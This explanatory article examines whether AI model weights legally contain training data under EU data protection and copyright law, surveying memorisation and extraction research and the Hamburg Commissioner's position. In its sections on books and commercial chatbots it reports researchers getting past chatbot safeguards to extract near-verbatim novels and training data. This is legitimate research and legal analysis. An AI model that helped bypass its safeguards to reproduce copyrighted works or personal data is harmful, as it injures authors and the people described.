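# Whether trained AI models legally contain their training data, and what this means for orders to remove capabilities

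## What a trained model is, and why the law asks what is inside it

Developers make an AI model by running a learning procedure over a very large collection of text, images or other material. Much of it is about living people, and much of it is under copyright. The result is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Nobody can read the training material by opening the file, but the model reproduces some of it when people use it. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the file contains the material in a sense that data protection law or copyright law recognises.

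The disagreement matters in practice when a developer had no right to use some of its training data. Suppose a company scraped a database of court records, trained a language model on it together with much of the public web, and now sells a chatbot built on that model. An authority that finds the scraping unlawful could order the company to delete the court records, but the chatbot would work as before because a finished model runs without its training data. It could also order the company to stop the chatbot from giving certain answers, or to alter or delete the model's weights. Whether it may order changes to the weights depends largely on what the law takes them to contain. A similar problem arises if a law requires a developer to remove a dangerous ability from a model, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon, because someone must again specify which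 part of the product the order applies to.

### How a sentence changes the weights

Before a large language model (LLM) processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, pieces that are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word, from a fixed stock of some tens of thousands. If one of the scraped pages contained the invented sentence "Ilse Brandvold lost her licence for drink-driving.", the tokeniser might cut it into twelve tokens: Il / se / Brand / vold / lost / her / licence / for / drink / - / driving / and the full stop. Each token has a number. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information gives a real example. OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-3 cuts the German question "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?" into twelve tokens, with "I" as number 40 and "st" as number 301. Nothing in the text has been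 lost at this stage, because anyone with the tokeniser's list can turn the numbers back into the sentence.

The model then converts each token number into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the token in relation to the others, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers used in this arithmetic, and training adjusts them. A modern LLM has billions of them. Meta's Llama 3, an example in the Hamburg paper, came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the larger version takes up about 140 gigabytes.

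Training is an exercise in prediction. Given "Ilse Brandvold lost her", the model computes a probability for every token in the stock as the next one. Early on, "licence" might get 0.002, well behind "job" or "way". The training program scores this with a quantity called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln(0.002) ≈ 6.2

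The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. Afterwards the probability of "licence" might be 0.003 and the loss 5.8. The program does this for every position in the sentence and for a batch of other texts in the same step, then takes the next batch.

The sentence therefore leaves a tiny change spread over billions of weights, rather than a record, and other texts keep changing those weights too. Part of the change only makes the model better at predicting what drivers lose after drinking, which has nothing to do with Ilse Brandvold. Another part may tie the tokens of her name to the offence. A rough way to tell is to swap the name. If the finished model completes the sentence just as readily for "Petra Nyqvist", training probably left only a turn of phrase, but if it does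 so only for Brandvold, training left something about her. Researchers have measured how often models keep near-exact copies of training text, and they find that repetition in the training data makes such copies more likely.

The Hamburg paper uses "embeddings" for this whole learned structure. Strictly, embeddings are what the first layer produces, and most of an LLM's weights are in later layers. An argument that tokens and their embeddings contain no information about a particular person therefore does not yet cover most of the file.

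### How a prompt becomes an answer

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. Running the model to get an answer is called inference. When a user types "Who is Ilse Brandvold?", the tokeniser turns the question into numbers, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The answer grows token by token, and the model does not look up a stored sentence at any step.

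The chance of getting a particular sentence is the product of the chances of its tokens, each computed in the light of those before it. For the eight tokens that follow Brandvold's name:

P(rest of the sentence | name) = P(t₅ | t₁…t₄) × P(t₆ | t₁…t₅) × … × P(t₁₂ | t₁…t₁₁)

If the weights give each of the eight a probability of 0.95, the sentence comes out word for word in about 66% of attempts. If they give each a probability of 0.1, it comes out once in a hundred million attempts. Whether a model "can produce" a text is therefore a matter of degree, and a legal test that depends on it has to set a threshold probability.

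Nobody can tell from a chatbot's answer alone where its words came from, either. They may come from training, through the model's weights. They may also match the training data by chance, which the Hamburg Commissioner points out can happen with LLM output, and drink-driving is a common offence. Or the chatbot may have just found a news story through a web search and included it with the question it sent to the model.

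### The model and the system around it

The web search is a reason for lawyers to separate the model from the system. The model is the weights and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that uses the weights. The system is everything a customer deals with. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction, since it treats a model as needing further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. In a chatbot, those components typically include filters on inputs and outputs, and often a database or search engine that adds material to the prompt.

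An output filter that blocks every answer containing "Brandvold" does not change the model's weights. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) base their account of copyright on this distinction between a model and the system around it. They call a piece of training data memorised when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. On their view, memorised material is in the model even if the design of the surrounding system keeps users from seeing it.

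How well a filter works depends on who has the weights. Some companies keep them on their own servers and let customers send prompts through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. These companies control the filters, can watch for attempts to extract training data, and can replace the model quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model, copy it, change it and run it without a filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

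The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes account of this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). An authority may judge a public model differently from one that only a company's employees can access, because an unknown number of people could attack the public model using unknown methods. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider what someone could extract through direct access to the model, as well as through queries.

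### The legal terms

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the basis of data protection law in the EU. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and processing as any operation on such data, including collection, recording and storage. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how the data is processed, and is responsible for that processing. Supervisory authorities are public bodies that enforce the rules. One of them, the Hamburg Commissioner, covers a single German state.

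Much of the argument about AI models depends on the meaning of "identifiable". Under Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the controller or by another person. The relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. Information that does not relate to an identifiable person by this standard is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. A file of model weights could therefore lose its anonymous status, without any change to the weights, because someone published a cheaper way to extract personal data from it.

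Encoding alone does not make information anonymous. The Hamburg paper gives the example of a library card that shows only a row of digits, which can be personal data for anyone with access to the library's database. The Brandvold sentence therefore remains personal data as a list of twelve token numbers. The two bodies disagree about its status once training has spread it across the weights. The Hamburg Commissioner concludes that an LLM stores no personal data. The EDPB holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that this must be assessed case by case. It adds that a model's output may be personal data even when it is inaccurate, so the rules could still apply to a false statement that Brandvold lost her licence for fraud.

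EU legislators are now revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus package. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. In a joint statement, *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the change. The member states rejected it in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

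An earlier draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), covers sensitive data, such as health information, that is accidentally "memorised in the AI system or AI model". If removing the data would mean re-engineering the model, the controller would instead have to keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The passage is a recital in a June draft, so it isn't binding, but its wording presupposes that a model can hold personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg view.

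Copyright law starts from a different concept, reproduction. The EU's Copyright Directive of 2001 gives authors the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit temporary or permanent copies of their works, in any form, in whole or in part. Under US law, a copy is an object from which the work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that a human need not be able to read it directly. Neither wording makes clear whether a file of weights counts as a copy. The same paper sets out a theory that a model is a copy of every work it can produce, even if nobody ever prompts it to. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) replies that reconstructing a text from a model with existing methods does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy.

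A finding under one of these laws does not carry over to the other. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, so it probably does not cover the sentence about Brandvold, which is a bare statement of fact. Every paraphrase of that sentence is still personal data, however. Copyright does protect a novel's wording, but the characters are invented and have no data protection rights.

### What turns on the answer

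Storing personal data counts as processing it, so if the weights hold personal data, a company that keeps the file on a server needs a legal basis even if it never runs the model. Publishing the weights would pass the data on, and any business that downloaded them for its own purposes would become a controller too. Brandvold could ask each such business to erase her data, subject to the GDPR's conditions, and a supervisory authority could order the erasure without a request from her. Similarly, if the weights hold a copyrighted work, every copy of the file would be a reproduction, and whoever makes it would need permission or a statutory exception.

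If the weights contain no personal data, far fewer remedies are available. According to the Hamburg Commissioner, storing an LLM on a company's server then has no relevance under data protection law, and only the developer is responsible for unlawful training, which doesn't affect businesses that later use the model. Brandvold keeps her rights to access, correction and erasure, but she can exercise them only against the chatbot's operator and only for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, so in practice she might get a filter.

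The EDPB agrees that the GDPR would not apply to the operation of a demonstrably anonymous model, and that unlawful training would not affect that later use. But an authority may still impose corrective measures for the training itself. The measures the EDPB lists range from a fine to erasure of the dataset or, where proportionate, the model. An authority could therefore still order a developer to erase its model, even if the developer shows that the weights contain no personal data.

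*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) counts more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. Most concern training, where the developers concede that they made copies but defend them as fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. Courts and litigants paid little attention to whether a model's weights are themselves copies until November 2025, when a German and an English court ruled on the question within days of each other and reached opposite conclusions.

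## Memorisation: how much training data can be got back out of a model

Researchers cannot read training data directly from a model's weights, so they test what they can get the model to produce and infer from the output what the weights store. This inference is valid only under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement about how far models store their training data comes from researchers setting different conditions.

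### Memorisation, regurgitation, extraction and reconstruction

Cooper and Grimmelmann define memorisation by what someone can reconstruct from the model. Reconstruction means getting a copy of training data out by any means, including ones that bypass the model's normal way of generating text. Regurgitation is when the copy appears in the model's output, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user deliberately causes. If someone asks a chatbot for help with an essay and receives three paragraphs of a newspaper article, the model has regurgitated the article. A lawyer who types in the article's opening to get the rest is attempting extraction.

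On this account, memorisation happens during training, and regurgitation is only a symptom of it. A model may never output the text it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such a model to Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten from its search snippets but keeps scans of whole books in its database.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of reasoning after The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper had shown ChatGPT continuing its articles almost word for word, and OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. Cowen said that with a sufficiently exact way of measuring a toothpick and decoding the result, one could find that day's Times in the toothpick too. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that such a procedure would find any text, because the instructions for measuring already contain the message. ChatGPT continued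 the articles with words that were not in the prompt, so they must have come from the model. This argument is convincing for a long and distinctive passage, but the model might have guessed a short or predictable one.

### Membership inference and correct guesses

Membership inference is more modest than extraction because it only tests whether a text the tester already has was in the training set. A simple method is to compute the model's loss on the text and classify the text as training data if the loss is below a cut-off. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that this sometimes worked very well (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance) on models from which they could not extract a single passage. Showing that a text was in the training set therefore does not prove that anyone can extract it from the model.

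It is hard to establish even whether a large model was trained on a particular text. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their results and checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It predicts that the loss method does no better than chance on an average text if the model was trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, which they say is true of all contemporary language models. A membership test that does not detect a text is therefore poor evidence that a company did not use it.

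Conversely, a model can produce a training text without having memorised it. For example, a model asked to add two numbers can give the right answer even if it never saw that sum. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, then gave them the beginnings of training passages and of passages they had never seen. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed both kinds at nearly the same rate, so the apparent extractions came from good prediction rather than memorisation.

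Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this comparison into a general test. They compare the probability a model assigns to a training passage with the probabilities it assigns to similar passages that cannot have been in its training data, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. They accept a claim of memorisation only if the training passage scores higher than almost all of the others. In one experiment they gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether the next ten tokens it produced matched the original text exactly. They matched for about 7.5% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the passages not in the training data, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

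They also re-ran an earlier method that counts a sentence as memorised if a short enough prompt can make the model produce it. The method succeeded on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and just as well on a basketball player's 2026 remark, made years after the model was trained. The sentence about Ilse Brandvold's licence is only twelve tokens long, so a claim that a model had memorised it would need the same kind of check against a sentence the model could not have seen.

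### The probability of a passage

Since the chance of a passage is the product of the chances of its tokens, small differences per token add up quickly. Suppose a passage is 50 tokens long and the model gives each token the same probability:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60% of tries

0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5% of tries

In the second case, a user would need about 135 tries for an even chance of seeing the passage at least once. If the passage were 100 tokens long, the chance on each try would fall to 0.0027%, and the number of tries needed would rise to about 26,000.

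Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage without generating it repeatedly. In a method called probabilistic extraction, they run the model once over the whole passage and multiply the probabilities it gave to each token that actually came next. The older standard test has the model pick its most probable token at every step and checks whether the output matches the original exactly. This yes-or-no test can miss much of the text that could be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using Meta's Llama 1 13B. The output of the older test differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so it counts as a failure. But the model has a 14% probability of producing the exact text, about one try in seven, and at least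 a 72% probability of producing either the exact text or a near-identical version.

It is hard to say where on this scale a model begins to "contain" a passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or an average of about 87% per token. They chose this as a cautious threshold for scientific evidence and say the law may need a different one.

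The comparison with unseen text puts the scientific threshold much lower. In their 2026 test, Cooper and colleagues calculate that, for Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token book passages, a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, is already too high for general predictability to explain. A passage at 10⁻²⁰ has left a detectable trace in the weights, but no user will ever get it by chance. They therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of tries.

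"Contains" could thus mean that training left a measurable trace of the text, that a determined person with the weights could recover it, or that an ordinary user would get it by asking. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that courts will require extraction to be straightforward. How straightforward it is depends partly on how someone runs the model. According to the books study, a search procedure that follows several likely continuations at once can sometimes recover in a single try a passage that ordinary random sampling would produce only about 0.1% of the time. Anyone with the weights can use that procedure, but chatbot customers usually can't.

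### Why a model can hold some texts but not most

A model's capacity limits how much training data it can memorise. To measure this capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to record the sequences with the help of the model's predictions. The reduction from the original number of bits is the amount the model has stored.

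Models with room to spare stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, with averages of 3.5 to 3.8 depending on the numerical precision of the weights. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter:

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

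29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Text needs far more than that. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits if nothing helps to predict it. Even if grammar and context reduced this to 3 bits, the model's entire capacity would hold only about 10 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of what it was trained on, so the model cannot be a compressed copy of all its training data.

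The model can easily hold particular works, however. At the same 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up 300,000 bits, or about 0.001% of the capacity. The figure of 0.002 bits per token is only an average, so a model could use a great deal of capacity on a few texts and none on most. A defendant can therefore use the capacity argument to defeat a plaintiff who says that the model stores everything, but not one who owns the copyright in a single very famous book.

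The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is less certain than the conclusion. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and got about 0.8, and an earlier estimate that Morris and colleagues cite was around 2. The 3.6 figure also comes from models of at most 20 million parameters, so it may not hold for a model as large as 8 billion. But even if the true capacity were ten times higher, the model would have only 0.02 bits for each token of its training text.

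### Books in open-weight models

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published what Cooper and colleagues call the original paper on extracting training data from large language models. It showed that GPT-2 had memorised particular training examples, including personal information. Researchers then measured extraction in two ways. Those with access to the training data could prompt a model with the first part of a known text and check for the rest. Others attacked a model without having the data, then looked for its output on the public internet. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the first kind of result as a loose upper bound on how much an attacker could recover, and the second as a loose lower bound. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got past the safeguards of an early version of ChatGPT and recovered verbatim training data.

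Most of this work reported averages. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. An average is of little use to a court that has to decide about one book, so Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in individual books. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 that circulated by torrent and that Meta, among others, used for training. Half were a random sample. The other half included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, at each step giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 14 open-weight models.

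They then worked out how much of a book lies within passages whose probability meets a given threshold. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel and *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Share of book in passages with probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
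| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sampled passages from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% was extractable even at the 0.1% threshold. Models of similar size also differed widely. At that threshold, the researchers could extract 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, though it is unknown whether the last two were trained on Books3.

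Two checks make it unlikely that these results are lucky guesses. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, produced only widely quoted lines, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. They got copyright notices and popular quotations, but no passage of the books' own text had a probability above 10⁻¹³ per cent.

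Every prompt in the main experiment came from the book itself, so high probabilities for separate passages do not guarantee that the model can produce a whole book in order. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B just the beginning of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. They supplied nothing else except chapter headings, which their program inserted when the model tried to stop. The model generated all 304 pages with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case. It is the clearest example so far of a model from which anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can get an entire work.

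Tests that demand an exact match miss some memorised text. In their March 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five edits in a 50-token passage. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%, compared with 0.61% under the old yes-or-no test. The rate for passages written after the model's training stayed near zero. Many of the differences were trivial. One passage from *The Great Gatsby* had no chance of appearing exactly as in the training copy, but a 78% chance of appearing with a different space around a dash. A reader would consider it the same text, but a filter that looked only for exact matches would let it through.

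### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to chatbots train them to refuse some requests and add filters, so results from open-weight models don't necessarily apply to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such products in August and September 2025. They asked each one to continue a book's opening and, if it did, kept asking for more. They counted only long stretches of near-verbatim text.

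The researchers extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass safeguards. After bypassing the safeguards on the other two products, they extracted 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These are the best results for a book already known to be heavily memorised. The researchers tried eleven books in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

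The companies have since released newer models, so the percentages apply to 2025 products. They still show that a model behind a company's own interface can hold most of a novel, and that the interface does not always stop people from extracting it. Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and waited 90 days before publishing. After the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

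### Personal data

Personal data is harder to test because it is often short and easy to guess. Researchers also need to know what was in the training data, which most developers of current models do not publish, so they tend to work with older open models. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a public training set that by their estimate contains more than 12 million email addresses. They checked a sample by hand and found 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They then prompted Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model completed 2.7%. The larger model reproduced about 20% of the email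 addresses but no more than 5% of the phone numbers.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such figures mostly reflect clues in the prompt. If the preceding text names Jane Doe and her employer, a model can combine jane.doe@ with the company's domain without having memorised the address. They tested email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages on three multilingual models. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers, nearly all in response to prompts that already contained most of the answer. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero. Asking the models for lists of addresses without naming anyone also produced very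 few real ones.

The two studies used different models, languages and training data, so the second does not refute the first. Subramani and colleagues did not control for clues, which probably inflates their figure for email addresses. Luo and colleagues' control may make their figure too low, because it also excludes memorised addresses that happen to resemble the owner's name. They do establish that a correct email address in a model's output is weak evidence that the weights hold it.

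Both studies look for exact strings, so they miss paraphrases, which are also personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) proposes a definition that covers paraphrases, under which a model holds personal data if someone can recover from it a link between a person, a property and a value, such as Brandvold, driving licence, lost. A model that reports her offence in new words has not regurgitated anything in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense, but its output is still about her.

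By that measure, models hold a good deal about well-known people. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a large set of facts that researchers extracted from a leading model by questioning it. The set gives a religion for some 82,000 subjects, an ethnicity for about 50,000 and a sexual orientation for about 4,600, mainly where this is relevant to why the person is notable. It also contains two phone numbers and one email address. Direct questions about named people may bring out more. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) asked Llama 3.2 for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, and concluded that current models are particularly likely to leak these kinds of data.

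Nolte and colleagues infer from the evidence of memorisation that some models are themselves personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner disagrees, holding that an LLM stores no personal data. The evidence of memorisation is much stronger for a politician whose details appear on thousands of pages than for someone like Brandvold, who appears on one.

### What raises and lowers memorisation

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation. Each time a text comes up in training, the program adjusts the weights towards it again. In the books study, Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models, from four companies, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites reproduce. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which studied models given additional training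 on a smaller dataset, found that how often an item of personal data appeared in that dataset was a poor guide to whether the model would reveal it. The language of the text made a clear difference.

Larger models memorise more. When Cooper and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, they could extract 240 passages from the 7-billion-parameter model, 535 from the 13-billion-parameter model and 4,324 from the 70-billion-parameter model. Newer Llama models also generally memorise more of particular books than older ones of about the same size. Longer prompts extract more text too, but that text is already in the weights. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

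Rarity also affects memorisation, though less obviously. A model can predict an ordinary sentence from patterns it shares with thousands of others, so storing that sentence would do little to lower the model's loss. An unusual name or a random string of digits has no such pattern, so the model can lower its loss on it only by storing it. Luo and colleagues cite a study of 95 languages that linked memorisation to rarely seen tokens, at least among similar languages. A text that is both unusual and often repeated, such as a well-known poem, is therefore likely to be memorised. An unusual text that appears only once may change the weights too little for the effect to survive the rest of training.

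A developer can address some of these causes before training. It can remove duplicates, though a popular novel will still turn up in quotations and excerpts on many sites. It can filter out personal data, as Subramani and colleagues recommend. They cite earlier work in which filtering also reduced memorisation of items the filter had missed. Training a smaller model, or using more text per parameter, leaves less capacity for each item, but a smaller model is usually less able, and using more text per parameter makes training more expensive.

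## The Hamburg argument that a language model stores no personal data

When the Hamburg Commissioner published its discussion paper in July 2024, hardly any data protection authority had taken a position on what a language model's weights contain. The Commissioner wanted to start a debate and to help companies and public bodies that planned to use the technology. The paper puts forward three theses:

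1. An LLM contains no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the GDPR. The system around it may process personal data, above all in its output, and must then comply.
2. People's rights to access, correct and erase their data cannot apply to the model. They apply to the system's inputs and outputs.
3. A developer that trains an LLM on personal data must obey the GDPR, but its failure to do so does not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

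The paper works through the consequences for companies in several situations.

| What the company does | What the Commissioner expects of it |
|---|---|
| Runs a model on its own server | Nothing for storing the file. It should keep the developer's safeguards, add its own filters against extraction, and be able to honour people's rights over inputs and outputs. |
| Uses a provider's model through an API | It should choose a provider that protects against extraction, and settle in advance which of them is responsible for what. People's rights over inputs and outputs apply here too. |
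| Fine-tunes a model, that is, trains it further on its own data | It should use as little personal data as possible and prefer synthetic data. It needs a legal basis for any personal data it does use. |
| Uses a model that someone else trained unlawfully | Nothing on account of the training, for which only the developer is responsible. |

The Commissioner also holds that the GDPR's accuracy principle does not apply to a model, so Ilse Brandvold could not demand that anyone correct the weights. The Commissioner advises installing filters without conceding that the weights contain her data, and in a footnote to that advice doubts whether even records extracted from a model are personal data.

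### The steps of the argument

The reasoning behind the first thesis, on which the second depends, has four steps:

1. Training breaks text into tokens, and a token carries no information about anyone.
2. The weights record general patterns in how tokens relate to one another. They lack the targeted link to a person that EU courts have found in identifiers such as vehicle numbers.
3. Getting training data out of a model takes disproportionate effort or unlawful means, and EU law disregards both.
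4. The model therefore contains no personal data, and storing it is not processing.

The Commissioner uses the claims about tokens and patterns to argue that the weights do not "relate to" anyone, which is one part of the legal definition of personal data. The paper expressly says that, if so, it doesn't matter how easily someone could identify a person with the model's help. The claim about effort is a fallback argument about whether the person is "identifiable", so a critic has to answer both arguments.

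### Fragments that carry no information

The paper's example is the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). The tokeniser splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The same "M" appears in "LLM", and the "ogen" at the end of "gelogen" also ends "personenbezogen", the German for "personal" in "personal data". The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", but that in other contexts "he" follows it, making "Mühe" ("effort"). The Commissioner concludes that neither the tokens nor these learned patterns are about Mia Müller.

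That is true of each token, but it is equally true of each letter on a paper index card. Information can also exist only in a combination. Suppose a clerk hides someone's birth year, 1946, by splitting it into a random number, 731, and the remainder, 1,215. Neither number alone reveals anything about the year, but anyone who has both and knows to add them can recover the year. The Commissioner would therefore have to show that the weights in combination hold no information about a person.

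David Rosenthal, a lawyer at the Swiss firm VISCHER, makes this objection in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), using the example of a scanned CV saved as a JPEG. The file is a series of numbers that describe an image. Nobody can recognise a person in those numbers without a program to display the image, but the file still contains the CV. Nolte and colleagues make the same point about MP3 and PDF files, and argue that the GDPR applies regardless of how information is encoded. Rosenthal also criticises the Hamburg paper for looking only at tokens and embeddings, which leaves out most of the weights.

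The paper's example name also makes the claim look stronger than it is. Many people could be called Mia Müller, so a sentence containing that name may not identify anyone without further context. The claim is harder to defend when a model links a rare name, such as Ilse Brandvold, to an offence.

### General patterns and particular people

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has not ruled on whether an LLM stores personal data, so the Commissioner reasons from its decisions on IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers, exam answers, an official's memo on a residence application, and the string of characters that records a website visitor's choices about advertising. The Commissioner argues that in each case the information serves to point to a specific person or that person's property, and that a model's weights have no such function.

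The list fits this description poorly. Exam answers do not serve to identify the candidate, and the memo was personal data because it described the applicant's nationality, marital status and work. In *Nowak*, the 2017 exam case, the court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Content alone can be enough. A model's association between a named woman and a driving offence is linked to her by its content, whatever the developer's purpose in training the model. Rosenthal also points out that Article 4 of the GDPR treats an identifier as only one way to connect information to someone.

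Denmark's data protection authority had reached Hamburg's conclusion in October 2023 by comparing an AI model to a statistical report. According to the Hamburg paper, which cites the Danish guidelines, a report that contains only conclusions and aggregated figures is not personal data, even though producing it required processing personal data. The Danish authority regards an AI model the same way, as merely the result of processing.

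The comparison fits much of what a model learns. If it learns from thousands of court reports that drunk drivers lose their licences, that is a statistical fact about drivers. But a statistical report protects people because each figure combines many of them, and a table with only one person in a cell can disclose that person's details. Training combines documents rather than people, and a thousand documents may all be about the same person. Rosenthal gives the example of Donald Trump's date of birth, which appears in a great many texts and which OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably states when asked. Nolte and colleagues add that nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get back information about that person.

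The view still has supporters. The lawyer Flemming Moos published an article reaching the same conclusion at about the same time, and large providers also maintain that their models contain no personal data (VISCHER, 2024). In the United States, the International Center for Law & Economics' brief *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) argues that an LLM's parameters encode probabilities of token sequences and are nothing like the rows of a database. Its author's Truth on the Market article, *The AI Filing Cabinet That Isn't There*, warns against basing policy on the idea that LLMs are searchable stores of personal data. This is a good argument against treating every name in the training data as a retrievable entry, but it doesn't establish that information must sit in a database to be personal data. The brief is also about American privacy law, so it supports the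 Hamburg reading of the GDPR only indirectly.

### Testing whether the model holds a fact

The Commissioner is right that a model's answer may be newly made up. Rosenthal accepts this, and proposes to test for it by changing the question and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The model probably holds the information if the answer stays the same, and is probably making it up if the answer varies.

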